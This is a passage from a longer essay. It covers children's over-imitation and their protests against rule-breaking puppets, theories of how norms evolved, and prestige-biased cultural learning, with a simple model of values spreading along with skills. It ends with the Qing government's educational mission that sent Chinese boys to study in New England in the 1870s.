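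Some children saw the woman turn to them and show them the action. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, without paying them any attention. A third group saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" Each child had four chances to protest at what the puppet did, and the average number of protests was 1.56 in the first group, 1.13 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, so the children did not need a teacher to find fault with the puppet, though they did need to see somebody act on purpose.

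The second experiment, with another 48 children, used rubbish such as a piece of bark or a crumpled sandwich wrapper. An adult found the objects on the child's chair and put them in a bin bag, and someone later took them out. The children had no reason to think there was an established way to push such things across a table. They protested less often than in the first experiment, but the pattern was the same, with averages of 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19.

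Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where there are none. They mention the philosopher David Hume, who is associated with the principle that we cannot infer how things ought to be from how they are. The children made this inference when they took what one person did once as what anybody should do.

The children who saw deliberate actions with rubbish objected to what the puppet did only about one time in five, so "promiscuous" is a strong word. Schmidt and colleagues also counted as protests some remarks that did not necessarily express a rule. A child who told the adult, "He does it differently!" may only have been pointing out something interesting. Still, children who had seen the accident could have made the same remark but almost never did.

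### When children drop the step

Children are selective about which useless steps they copy. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which the useless action made the experimenter lose something she valued. Children then performed it less often, even when she had presented it as the proper way to play, and their criticism of the puppet changed too. Children were less careful about their own losses. In a 2011 study by Lyons and others, they kept performing useless steps in a race against an orangutan puppet and lost repeatedly. They may have thought the steps were rules of the race, which they would have had to break to win.

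Children might also care who the demonstrator is. Schleihauf and Hoehl, in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this with 89 children of about five, 28 of whom saw no demonstration. The other 61 watched one adult tear up a picture that a second adult had just painted, while a third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet of paper. Either the wrongdoer or the helper then showed the child how to take a marble out of a clear box, first performing four useless actions, including pushing a lever on the box and clapping. The child had a turn alone. The other adult then took out a marble directly, and the child had a second turn.

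On the first turn, children copied the wrongdoer about as much as the helper, even though they had just seen her destroy someone's picture and were unlikely to want to be like her. They copied much less on the second turn, after seeing the quick way. Schleihauf and Hoehl estimate that the chance of a child performing any given useless action fell from 43.6 to 17.7 per cent. They think that children first copy whatever an adult does to the box without much thought, and consider whether to continue only when they see another way.

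The researchers expected the demonstrator's character to affect what children did on the second turn, but the evidence for that is weak. Children who had learned the useless actions from the helper still performed more of them on that turn than children who had seen no demonstration. For those who had learned from the wrongdoer, the difference was too small to rule out chance. However, the helper and wrongdoer groups averaged 1.21 and 0.97 useless actions out of four, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them. Even if the children liked the helper more, that may have had little effect on how they opened a box.

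The children who saw no demonstration also show why a control group is necessary. Half of them pushed the useless lever anyway, and less than 60 per cent did so after a demonstration, so copying explains very little of the lever-pushing. But only 3 of these 28 children pressed a useless button on the side of the box, compared with 45 of the 61 who had just watched an adult press it.

### Adults at the zoo

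Adults also copy useless steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the games in a visitors' area at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher dressed as another visitor opened the box using some useless steps, laughed at the note she found inside, put everything back and moved on. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied all or some of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 people who had not seen her did anything similar. The 35 adults in the first group copied about as much as the children.

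None of the visitors knew they were in an experiment, and the woman had not spoken to them. Most of them are unlikely to have wanted to please a stranger who had already moved on to another game. They may have thought the extra steps were part of the puzzle, since people in a games area are not usually in a hurry to finish. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss over-imitation as something children do only for psychologists.

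Over-imitation generally increases with age. Hoehl and colleagues report that children just under two copy almost none of the useless steps on this kind of box, and that adults copy nearly all of them. Upbringing affects when it begins. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, children aged four to seven hardly over-imitated, though adults did. One suggested explanation is how Aka parents raise their children and how little hierarchy their society has. Comparisons between Vanuatu and the United States also suggest that upbringing matters, since parents in Vanuatu value conformity more and their children copied more when learning a practical task.

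Familiarity with a task seems to reduce the copying of useless steps, because people who understand the task can see what they may leave out. When an adult added useless steps to an everyday task such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds did.

### Did norms begin with toolmaking?

Chimpanzees learn to use tools from each other, but they drop steps they can see are useless. In 2021, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offered an explanation of how humans came to care about the correct way to do things. His skill hypothesis is that the ability to follow norms first evolved as a way of learning and teaching difficult crafts, above all toolmaking.

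Someone making a stone hand-axe has to strike the stone in the right places, at the right angles and in the right order. She may not discover that a blow has ruined the axe until several blows later. A standard for each blow therefore helps her correct her aim before she sees the finished axe. A teacher can use the same standard to spot and correct a pupil's errors. Birch suggests that people who could guide their hands by such standards later applied the ability to matters unrelated to tools. Ritual may have been the intermediate step, because like a craft it consists of definite movements in a fixed order, although nobody can check the result. Norms about kinship and other abstract matters would have come later.

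Over-imitation fits this hypothesis well, because a learner who cannot tell which blows matter does best to copy them all and treat any departure as a mistake. But archaeologists cannot test the hypothesis directly, since a stone axe is evidence of its maker's skill but not of whether anyone scolded her for holding the stone wrongly.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the study with the bin bag, thinks Birch is wrong to start with an individual who measures her own actions against her own goal, and to bring in other people only later. Tomasello replied that norms began when people worked towards a joint goal, such as bringing down an animal. Each partner had to do what the role required of anyone, and each could hold the other to it. Groups later extended such standards to all their members.

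Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to the idea that craft shaped the human mind. In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012) he argued that our ancestors passed on skills through something like apprenticeship, in which adults organised their work so that children could take part and learn. But he too gives cooperation a large role in the history of norms. When people began to exchange favours over months or years, they had more to quarrel about, and explicit norms helped keep the peace.

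Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra question what should count as a norm. They start from patterns of behaviour that a community maintains socially, and they leave open which mental abilities sustain those patterns, so other animals might have norms too. By this definition, a toolmaker's private sense of a good blow becomes a norm only if others in her group encourage the right blow or discourage the wrong one.

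The puppet experiments cannot settle this dispute, because a three-year-old in Leipzig has spent her life among people who both use tools and cooperate. They do show that children today apply standards of technique to others even without a joint project. The child and the puppet were not working together, and the way the puppet moved a piece of bark did her no harm.

### A right way to do it, and no idea why

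Many of these children learned that people *ought* to perform a technique in a certain way. Kenward's five-year-olds planned to perform a step although many could not say what it was for. A person can therefore pass on a norm without passing on any purpose. The children already wanted the sticker before the lesson began, and they never learned that the adult's aim was to study them.

A child who thinks that the game is "daxing" does take on a new goal. She wants to dax, not only to ring the bell, and she may be disappointed in a puppet that doesn't dax. But this is a goal within the activity, and children who share it may still have different reasons for taking part, just as two footballers can both insist on playing by the rules when one plays for love of the game and the other for his wages.

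The experiments are also very short. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, children kept using the useless steps when they thought the session was over. But Hoehl and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which children of similar ages mostly over-imitated during the experiment, then switched to the efficient method once the adult had declared it finished. If a norm can fade within minutes of the end of a game, we can infer little from it about what an apprentice will do when she has her own shop. She may keep tapping the side of the bowl for years, and scold anyone who forgets, without caring whether the town still has a slow-fermented rye.

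## Why learners copy more of a successful person than the skill

The children in these experiments usually had only one adult to copy, but an apprentice in a town with several bakers has to choose between them. If most apprentices choose the same few bakers, those bakers' habits and opinions may spread through the whole trade along with their way of making bread.

Researchers who study cultural evolution try to explain changes of this kind by treating techniques, beliefs and tastes as things that people pass on to each other. Some become more common over the generations and others die out, roughly as genes do. But people can learn from anyone, not just their parents, and can improve on what they learn. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out much of the mathematics in their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

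Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, show how much people depend on such learning with the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out to cross Australia in 1860 and ran out of food on the way back. The explorers had seen Aboriginal people make bread from a fern called nardoo, so they made some too. But nardoo is poisonous unless the cook prepares it in a particular way, which they had not learned. They ate plenty of the bread, grew weaker and died.

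### Whom to copy

A beginner could taste every loaf in town and learn from whoever bakes the best one, but this would take a long time, and she may not yet know what a good loaf tastes like. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) distinguish this method from two easier ones. Learners with a success bias look for signs that somebody has done well, such as wealth or, in some societies, bigger yams. Learners with a prestige bias look for people other learners already pay attention to. The beginner might notice which bakery has just opened a second shop, or which baker the others call when their dough won't rise.

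With a conformist bias, learners copy the majority, which is useful when nobody stands out. Henrich and McElreath imagine hunters choosing between a blowgun and a bow. The blowgun is slightly better, but a hunter relying on his own experience has only a 60 per cent chance of noticing. If he also looks at what ten others use and goes with the majority, his chance of choosing the blowgun rises to about 75 per cent. This works only if the others have found out for themselves, because he learns almost nothing from their agreement if they have all copied each other.

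Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain why people look up to skilled individuals. Learners compete for time with the best people to learn from by offering them respect and help. A newcomer who does not know who is good can then find out by watching whom the others defer to. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this freely given respect from dominance, where people defer out of fear. The two can go together, as they probably did on the minarets in Sana'a, where apprentices admired the masters' bricklaying but could also lose their place by displeasing them.

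### The hunter and his charm

A learner who has found an expert must decide what to copy. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the research, describes Henrich and Gil-White's example of a successful hunter. The hunter may owe his success to his tracking, the way he makes his bows, a good night's sleep or a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp. He may also wear a magic charm. A young man who wants to hunt as well cannot tell which of these things matter, and testing them one at a time might mean years of poor hunting. He may do best to copy them all, because wasting a little effort on the charm is better than missing a diet that helps.

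Useless and even harmful traits can "hitchhike" in this way, as Henrich and McElreath put it. But the young man can pick up the habit of wearing a charm without taking on a new purpose. He wears it because it might bring him meat, which he already wanted. For a purpose to hitchhike, he would also have to copy what the hunter cares about.

Henrich and Gil-White write that people take on the opinions of those they admire, so they expect learners to copy more than the skill. This would make some sense, because what people care about can contribute to their success. A baker who loves her rye may taste every batch and so bake better bread. However, an apprentice who tastes every batch will get most of the benefit even if she doesn't love rye.

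### How a value can spread with a skill

If people copy experts wholesale, a value can spread even though it doesn't improve the skill. Suppose a learner could copy any of 100 people in a town, 20 of whom are highly skilled bakers. Fourteen of the bakers (70 per cent) believe that bakeries should close on Sundays, as do 24 of the other 80 people (30 per cent), so 38 per cent of the 100 hold the belief at the start.

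Suppose also that a learner is three times as likely to copy any given skilled person as any given other person. This is like a lottery in which each skilled person has three tickets and everyone else has one. There are 60 + 80 = 140 tickets, and the people who believe in closing on Sundays hold 42 + 24 = 66 of them. If every learner draws a ticket and copies everything about that person, 66/140 of the next generation, or about 47 per cent, will hold the belief. If learners copy only the baking from experts and take their view of Sundays from people chosen at random, the belief stays at 38 per cent.

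More generally, let *s* be the share of people who are skilled and *k* the number of times likelier that learners are to copy a skilled person. Let *a* be the share of skilled people who hold the value and *b* the share of the others who do. Then

change in the value's share = *s*(1 − *s*)(*k* − 1)(*a* − *b*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 9 percentage points. The term *a* − *b* measures how closely the value is associated with the skill. A value spreads in proportion to its association with whatever makes people worth copying, whether or not the value itself has merit. If skilled people are *less* likely than others to hold the value, it declines.

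If each generation copies the last in the same way, the belief rises from 47 to 58 per cent, then to 65, and levels off at 70. By then nearly everyone is a skilled baker, so learners have no reason to prefer one person to another. Conformist learners would hold the belief back at first. If each of them asked three random people in the original town and went with the majority, the belief's share would fall from 38 to about 32 per cent.

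A value may be associated with a skill by accident, as when a town's first good baker happened to go to church. Selection can also link the two, since apprentices who care about the craft may be more likely to finish their training. If the next apprentices copy everything about these trained bakers, some will acquire a devotion to the craft that they would not otherwise have had.

This depends on how many learners copy the whole person. If half do and the rest get their view of Sundays elsewhere, the belief rises half as much, to about 43 per cent.

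### A faster wheel

Copying everything is sensible only if learners often cannot tell why a technique works. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can improve a technique without knowing why it works. They used a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track. Participants moved a weight along each spoke to make the wheel cover one metre as fast as possible. Each participant had five tries, and the next person in a chain of five saw the last two settings and their results.

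According to a press release from CNRS, France's national research organisation, two factors determine the wheel's speed. The wheel rolls faster if the weights are close to the hub, because turning them then takes less energy. It also accelerates more if its centre of mass starts high. These aims conflict, since a participant can raise the centre of mass only by moving some weight away from the hub. After the five tries, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

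The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants did no better on the test of understanding. In some chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but Derex and colleagues found that this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most people wrote a theory about only one of the two factors, and those who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities.

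Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, doubt that the test measured what people had learned. They repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Again the wheels got faster, and scores on the ten pairs had no clear connection with speed. But when Högberg and colleagues marked the written theories for accuracy, the theories improved over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels wrote better ones. The participants had practised building wheels, but they were tested on comparing drawings of wheels. Högberg and colleagues also describe a partial replication in Lyon by Osiurak and others, in which people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even if nobody had passed anything on to them.

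Better theories in the Gothenburg chains do not necessarily mean that each person understood more, because everyone after the first person in each chain had read a predecessor's theory and could copy the good parts. Still, people in these chains probably learned something about how the wheel worked. The safer conclusion is that a technique can improve among people whose theories about it are partly wrong. A learner has good reason to copy such a technique closely, since her teacher may not know what makes it work.

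A learner who copies steps without knowing the reasons for them may regret it when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root, this way. They can succeed for generations, but if they lose their usual materials or have to adapt the method, they need to know why it worked.

The wheel studies support only the first half of the argument for wholesale copying, that people can use a good technique without fully understanding it. They don't test whether purposes spread, because the experimenters told every participant to make the wheel faster.

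### Four instructions out of thirty

Participants in the wheel experiments could read their predecessor's settings off a screen, but a horse rider has no such list. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, ask how people can pass on a skill when the expert cannot state it and the beginner does not know what to look at. In their mathematical model, a beginner learns most of her riding from the horse.

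They divide a practice into "facets", each a choice between two responses to a situation, such as lowering or raising the hands when the horse moves in a certain way. Some responses go well together. If lowered hands suit a relaxed back and raised hands suit a straight one, a rider who combines raised hands with a relaxed back will feel awkward. When there are many facets, these preferences conflict and no style satisfies them all, but some come fairly close. A rider who has learned one of these styles can feel when she slips out of it and can adjust until it feels right again, without knowing what she did wrong.

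The teacher only has to fix a few facets. She may call out "back straight!", or an angling teacher may tie a novice's wrist to the fishing rod. The learner obeys and adjusts everything else until it feels comfortable. In the model, the chance that she settles on a particular style is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that style's score, where

score = *β* Σ *r*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ + *τ* Σ *t*ᵢ *s*ᵢ.

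Each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on which response the learner chooses for that facet. The number *r*ᵢⱼ is positive if the responses for facets *i* and *j* feel better to the learner when they match, and negative if they feel better when they differ. The *t*ᵢ are the teacher's instructions, so the second sum includes only the facets she teaches. *β* is how sensitive the learner is to awkwardness, and *τ* is how closely she follows her teacher.

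Suppose a rider has only two facets, her hands *h* and her back *b*, and each is +1 when it matches the teacher's style. If the score without a teacher is 2*hb*, she has a 49 per cent chance of adopting the teacher's style, an equal chance of adopting the opposite one, and a small chance of an awkward mixture. If the teacher corrects only her back, the score becomes 2*hb* + 2*b* and her chance of adopting the teacher's style rises to 96 per cent, so she usually learns to raise her hands too, although nobody has mentioned them.

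Miton and DeDeo simulated a practice with 30 facets. When the teacher fixed four well-chosen facets, about 70 per cent of students ended up with her exact style. They compared this with students who copied all 30 facets separately and got each one wrong a sixth of the time. Both groups made five mistakes on average, but hardly anyone in the second group got everything right. The average implies that the 30 per cent who failed under the teacher got about 17 facets wrong each. Their bad habits support one another, which makes the habits hard to correct. Some beginning jugglers, for instance, pass the second ball from hand to hand instead of throwing it. This works well enough with two balls, so they have little reason to stop.

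The model therefore predicts that people who learn a tacit skill will mostly do it very well or very badly. A riding school could test this, but Miton and DeDeo report no data on real students. The model also assumes that the teacher corrects the right few things, though she cannot say why they are the right ones.

They also simulated many generations in which seven students voted on the style to teach next. A style might last for hundreds of generations and then disappear, and a series of short-lived styles would follow. Once lost, a style returned only by accident, much as Polanyi feared would happen to arts that a whole generation neglects.

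Students in this model pick up what nobody taught them because it fits the rest of the practice, whereas the young hunter copies the charm without knowing whether it fits anything. If the charm made no difference to the other facets and the teacher never mentioned it, a student in the model would be as likely to skip it as to wear it. The same reasoning can apply to values. Hurried work gives poor readings when measuring a sapphire crystal, so a physicist with a little guidance might learn patience largely from doing the measurements. But a baker can make excellent rye without caring whether supermarkets drive it out of the town, so an apprentice who comes to share her master's concern about that probably learns it from the master rather than from baking.

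### Does prestige carry over from one field to another?

Learners might take on such concerns from people they admire, but Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence that people copy the prestigious at all "mixed". In a computer game about designing arrowheads, adults tended to copy designs that other players had spent longer looking at. They still did so once they could see everyone's scores, although the attention a design received was unrelated to its score. By contrast, people liked a quotation no better when it was attributed to a famous person, such as Vincent van Gogh, than when it was attributed to an invented one. Children aged two to seven copied useless steps just as often from a woman whom onlookers ignored as from one whom they watched carefully.

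Field studies also give mixed results. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting did better on three of four tests of abilities that hunters need. The Tsimane of Bolivia respect good hunters, but in the village that researchers studied, formal education and fluent Spanish gave a man more influence over disputes, while hunting skill did not. Much of what people learn comes from whoever is nearby. In Fiji, women learn which foods to avoid during pregnancy mainly from their mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, although almost a quarter said that they had learned from a locally respected "wise woman".

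People seem to rely on prestige most when they cannot easily judge skill. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, put 800 people into groups of ten and showed them 80 blue and yellow dots for one second. Participants said which colour was more common, then chose a group member whose answer to copy. They could see each member's prestige, measured by how often others had copied that member, and recent accuracy. When they saw accuracy on only the last trial, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy. When they saw accuracy over the last ten trials, they gave prestige only 0.4 times as much weight.

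Popularity also led to more popularity. Morgan and colleagues estimated that a player with twice another's prestige had nearly seven times as much prestige-based influence. In most groups the popular players were better at the task, but when people saw only one past trial, several poor players became popular too. Values could spread the same way. If half the apprentices in a town train with one famous baker, the next generation's view of opening on Sundays may depend largely on hers, whatever most good bakers think.

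For values to spread in this way, admiration for a person's skill has to extend to other things about that person. Henrich and Gil-White were inconsistent about whether it does. They wrote that someone who doesn't care about hockey need not defer to an excellent hockey player, but also that prestigious people have influence beyond their field. Jiménez and Mesoudi found only one experiment on the question. In it, Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults choosing between unfamiliar things, while onlookers paid attention to one adult and ignored the other. The children tended to share the preferences of the adult who was watched, but only for the kind of thing she was choosing while the onlookers watched her. If she had been choosing food, the children followed her taste in food but not her choice of tools.

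Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, gave 397 adults a quiz on geography, art, languages and guessing weights. Participants could answer each question themselves or copy another player. In the second half, those who wanted to copy had to choose between two kinds of information about the other players. They strongly preferred to see a player's popularity, meaning how often others had copied that player, on the same topic rather than on a different topic or on all topics together. But when the only alternative was a meaningless player number, they usually chose to see popularity on a different topic. In that condition they copied on 7 per cent of questions, compared with 18 to 20 per cent in the conditions where they could see popularity on the same topic.

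So prestige does carry over to other topics, but mainly when people lack better information. Relying on it was reasonable in the quiz, because players who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on others. People outside the laboratory may know less about which abilities go together. Brand and colleagues suggest that somebody who knows little about science might ask a biologist about physics, but a physicist would not.

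Most of these experiments measured whose answers people copied, not whose values they adopted. Chudek's study comes closest to measuring values, since the children in it adopted an adult's preference for a food or an object. If adults are similarly selective, an apprentice is more likely to adopt her master's view of what bread is for than his politics, because people look up to him as a baker. The postdocs who took up patenting from their advisers fit this pattern, since patenting is part of some scientists' work. A better test of wholesale copying would be whether they also voted as their advisers did.

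## China's attempt to import Western technique without Western values

In the 1870s the government of China's Qing dynasty foresaw that students sent abroad to learn technical skills might also take on the opinions of the people who taught them, and it tried to prevent this. It sent 120 boys to New England to learn how Westerners built ships and guns. Chinese teachers went too, to keep the boys loyal and educate them in the Confucian classics, the basis of Chinese ethics and government. The government planned a fifteen-year stay but called them home in 1881, after six to nine years, partly because senior officials believed the boys were turning into Americans.

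### A plan built on immersion

China had lost two wars against Western powers since 1839, and reforming officials had begun to build arsenals and shipyards in what historians call the Self-Strengthening Movement. By most accounts, the idea of sending boys to America came from Yung Wing, who in 1854 had become the first Chinese graduate of Yale. Two powerful officials, Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang, proposed the plan to the emperor in 1871. According to *Stepping Forth into the World* (Rhoads, 2011), they justified it with a passage from the philosopher Mencius, who argued that if an official in the state of Chu wants his son to speak the language of Qi, the only effective way is to send him to live in Qi.

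The planners who sent Chinese boys to study in the United States took precautions against their picking up foreign manners along with technical skills. LaFargue (1941), in *Chinese Educational Commission to the United States*, found that the founding documents stated strictly practical aims, such as learning navigation, shipbuilding and arms manufacture. The boys also had to continue their Chinese studies. At intervals they had to assemble, listen to the Sacred Edict (a set of imperial moral instructions) and bow towards the emperor's palace, so that they would not forget their loyalty while "enclosed by foreign learning".

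The government also legally barred students from going into private business, becoming foreign citizens or leaving the programme early. In 1872 the father of one boy, Zhan Tianyou, signed a promise that his son would accept whatever post the government gave him and would not stay abroad to work.

Recruiters had trouble finding boys because success in China still depended on examinations in the Confucian classics, and few scholarly families wanted their sons to miss them. Of the 120 boys, 83 came from the southern province of Guangdong, including 39 from Yung Wing's home county. Rhoads could establish the social background of only about twenty boys, most of whose fathers were merchants, often in ports open to foreign trade. These families were more used to foreigners than most. They also had reason to want their sons to serve the state, because the government gave the boys the standing of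 people who had passed the lowest examination. Rong Kui, one of the students, recalled that some parents saw "a grand opportunity for their boys to achieve political distinction". Many boys therefore probably left home with some openness to the West and some ambition to become officials, rather than acquiring these in New England.

### Baseball and Sunday school

Most of the boys were between eleven and thirteen, and few spoke any English. Yung Wing placed them in small groups with families in Connecticut and western Massachusetts. They soon exchanged their long gowns for American clothes and developed a passion for baseball, and in 1878 they had a team in Hartford called the Orientals. Readex quotes American newspaper stories from 1881 about students who smoked, played poker and even cut off their queues, the long plaits that China's Manchu rulers required Chinese men to wear. Many of the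 boys converted to Christianity, and some organised a missionary society.

The students were less keen on their Chinese lessons. Every three months they had to go to the mission's headquarters in Hartford for extra ones, and they called the place "Hell House".

Rhoads nevertheless finds clear limits to the change. Only two students gave up the queue, only one formally joined a church, and none became an American citizen. But the mission had rules against all three, and it sent boys home for cutting off their queues, so a boy who kept his tucked under his collar may have done so out of loyalty to the emperor or because he wanted to finish school.

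### What alarmed the officials

Yung Wing ran the mission with Chen Lanbin, a classical scholar who had never left China before. In *End of the Educational Mission* (1909), a chapter of his autobiography, Yung recalls bitter arguments with Chen over the boys' clothes, expenses, games and attendance at Sunday school. Yung took the boys' side. He thought that life in China had smothered their energy and candour, and was delighted to see them run about.

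Wu Zideng took charge of the Hartford office later in the decade. According to Yung, he reported to Beijing that the students played more than they studied, ignored their teachers and had formed secret societies, and that most of them had become Christians. He warned that if this went on, they would lose their love of their country and return "good for nothing or worse than nothing".

Yung called Wu a crank and his reports malicious, so his account of them is not neutral. LaFargue found that Wu had in fact proposed closing the mission gradually and letting students already in college finish. He also found that Li Hongzhang, the mission's main protector after Zeng's death in 1872, had his own complaints. In 1879 Li wrote that he had repeatedly told Yung not to neglect the boys' Chinese education, and that Yung had ignored him.

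Li set out his view in a March 1881 letter to the Beijing office that handled foreign affairs. He thought most of the students had gone abroad so young that Western customs were bound to corrupt them. But he also complained about the cost and about Yung and Chen, whom he could not get to work together. He worried too that a sudden recall would offend the Americans, because former President Grant had asked him to let the boys continue. Li left the decision to the office, which ordered everyone home on 8 June. According to Andover's *Historical Context*, 43 of the students were in college by then, 20 of them at Yale.

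Cost alone can hardly explain the decision, because the mission's planned budget of 60,000 taels of silver a year was a tenth of the planned running costs of the navy yard at Fuzhou. But officials who doubted the boys would be of any use to China had good reason to resent even that expense.

American hostility to the Chinese played some part, though it is hard to say how much. Li had hoped that some students would train at the military academy at West Point and the naval academy at Annapolis, and a treaty of 1868 seemed to give them the right. Yung writes that the State Department curtly refused his application, and that Li's reaction convinced him the mission was finished. LaFargue found no record of such an application in the American archives, and points out that Li had learned as early as 1875 that Congress was unlikely to let foreigners in. But Rhoads states that Annapolis did turn the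 students away, although it had accepted Japanese ones. The refusal probably weakened Li's support for the mission, but he had kept it going for years after first learning that admission was unlikely.

LaFargue also blames anti-Chinese riots in Denver and Wyoming and the American government's disregard of the treaty. But the Rock Springs massacre in Wyoming took place in 1885 and Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1882, so neither can have caused a decision made in 1881, though Americans had been calling for exclusion throughout the 1870s.

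Noah Porter, the president of Yale, wrote a protest on behalf of the boys' teachers and hosts. He said they had given the students "the same knowledge and culture that we give to our own children". He meant to reassure, but an official in Beijing could have read this as an admission that the boys were being brought up in American culture. Porter added that if the boys had forgotten their Chinese, the Americans had never undertaken to teach it.

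### Home in Chinese shoes

Nearly all the students obeyed the order. LaFargue prints a letter in which one of them, Huang Kaijia, described the homecoming to his former hostess in Hartford. He had imagined a joyful crowd on the wharf at Shanghai. Instead, an official packed the students onto wheelbarrows, bystanders jeered at their badly cut clothes, and guards confined them for days in a filthy building. Huang complained about the smells, the mud and his Chinese shoes, which pinched. He was judging Shanghai by standards he had learned in Connecticut. But he had also expected his country to embrace him "in maternal kindness", and his hurt suggests that he still thought of it as his own. He later became a diplomat.

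LaFargue thought the government treated the students more like criminals than like men with valuable knowledge. Rhoads disagrees. After the first miserable days, the students received the same ranks as regular officials and went to work in the telegraph service, the Kaiping coal mines, the navy, a medical school and the diplomatic corps. Some felt the government was wasting their talents and left for foreign trading firms and American consulates.

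The students' American education became much more valuable after 1900, when further defeats had discredited the old order. Zhan Tianyou built the railway from Beijing to Zhangjiakou, the first that Chinese engineers built without foreigners. Liang Cheng became minister to Washington, and Liang Dunyan headed the foreign ministry. By then seven of the former students had died fighting for China against France and Japan.

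These careers suggest that most of the students still wanted to serve China, though they may have had other reasons for taking government posts. Their fathers had promised that they would accept them, and ambitious men could do well in office. Zeng and Li had wanted Western skills to protect the dynasty and its Confucian order, but serving China did not have to mean serving the dynasty. Tang Shaoyi, another of the boys, held high office under the Qing and then became the first prime minister of the republic that replaced it in 1912. He could reasonably have thought himself loyal to China throughout, but Zeng would have been appalled. Many people who had never been to Connecticut also gave up on the dynasty, so Tang need not have learned this from the Americans.

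### The ox and the horse

The thinking behind the mission was later summed up in the formula "Chinese learning as the substance, Western learning for use." In Chinese philosophy, a thing's substance is what it fundamentally is, and its use is what it does. The best-known defence of the formula is *Exhortation to Learn* (1898) by Zhang Zhidong, a provincial governor-general. Zhang wanted Confucian teaching to form people's characters and hold society together, while Western knowledge dealt with practical affairs.

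Zhang supported study abroad. In *China's Only Hope* (1900), an English translation of the book, he writes that a year of foreign travel is worth more than five years of study at home. He thought that the students in America had been too young, and that older, more experienced men would learn more. This fits the formula well, because a man who has spent twenty years on the classics already has the substance before he leaves. Zhang particularly recommended Japan. It was closer and cheaper than Europe, its customs were more like China's, and the Japanese had already selected and translated the important Western books.

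Zhang counted more Western knowledge as useful than Zeng and Li had in 1871. Their list covered mostly ships, guns and the mathematics behind them, while Zhang also wanted China's rulers to understand law, political economy and government policy. This makes the formula hard to test, because its defenders can move anything from "substance" to "use" once China turns out to need it.

Yan Fu, who had studied in Britain as a naval cadet and later translated British philosophers, attacked the formula in 1902. He argued that substance and use are two aspects of one thing. An ox's body is suited to carrying heavy loads and a horse's to covering long distances, and nobody has heard of an animal with the substance of an ox and the uses of a horse. Western learning likewise has its own substance, and anyone who tries to attach its uses to a Chinese substance will end up with neither. Huang (2001), in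 *嚴復的終極追尋*, a study of Yan's thought, explains that Yan saw almost systematic differences between the two civilisations and connected them with a political liberty that had developed in the West but not in China.

The students' lives support Yan's objection as it applies to governments. The Qing paid to train them, then kept them on the margins for nearly twenty years because the regular bureaucracy still promoted people who had passed the Confucian examinations. The three who had completed their degrees before the recall fared no better than the rest, so Rhoads doubts that another six years in America would have made much difference. The students' skills mattered most after China had begun to change its schools and offices.

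The comparison to an ox, which cannot learn to gallop, works less well for individuals. Zhan Tianyou learned to build railways without becoming an American. Yan himself is another exception. *厳復の初期言論活動について*, Wang's article on Yan's early writings, describes how Yan translated modern Western thinkers into difficult classical Chinese and added comments drawn from China's own philosophers.

The students seem to have lost some parts of the Chinese substance and kept others, though both Zhang and Yan wrote as if it were a single thing that a person either kept or lost. The students forgot much of their classical learning and disliked the rituals, and their manners became American, but most of them seem to have remained attached to China. Officials who heard about the baseball and inferred that the boys no longer cared about their country were mostly wrong.

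### Japanese spirit, Western technique

Japan had a similar slogan, *wakon yōsai*, or "Japanese spirit, Western technique". More than 200 Japanese studied at American colleges in the 1870s. Unlike the Chinese boys, they came almost entirely from noble and samurai families, and were generally older and better educated in their own language. In 1873 Japan also called its government-funded students home from America, because they cost too much and their work was poor, but it soon changed the programme and restarted it.

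In the same year the new Meiji government adopted Western clothes and hairstyles and lifted the ban on Christianity. From then on a Japanese student could wear a suit to church without breaking any rule, whereas Wu Zideng could report a Chinese boy for doing the same, even if the two felt equally loyal. Japan's leaders also changed the country's political system and founded schools that needed people with a Western education. They imported far more than technique, so their success does not show that a country can import technique alone.

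### Two communities with a claim on the same boy

Many of the boys spent longer in American homes than the Liberian tailors' apprentices spent with their masters, and they took up their hosts' manners, games and often religion. If long stays among people who share an aim were enough to pass it on, we might expect many of the boys to have wanted American lives. Some did. Two refused the mission's order to go home in 1880, and six others returned to America after the recall.

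The rest had a second community with a strong claim on them. Their families expected them home, Chinese teachers checked on them, and an official rank was waiting for them in China. About a third may have had a brother or cousin in the mission. With such support, a learner can change his manners, and even his standards of how to live, while keeping his main loyalty. We cannot tell which of these ties mattered most, or how many boys would have gone home if the government had let them choose.

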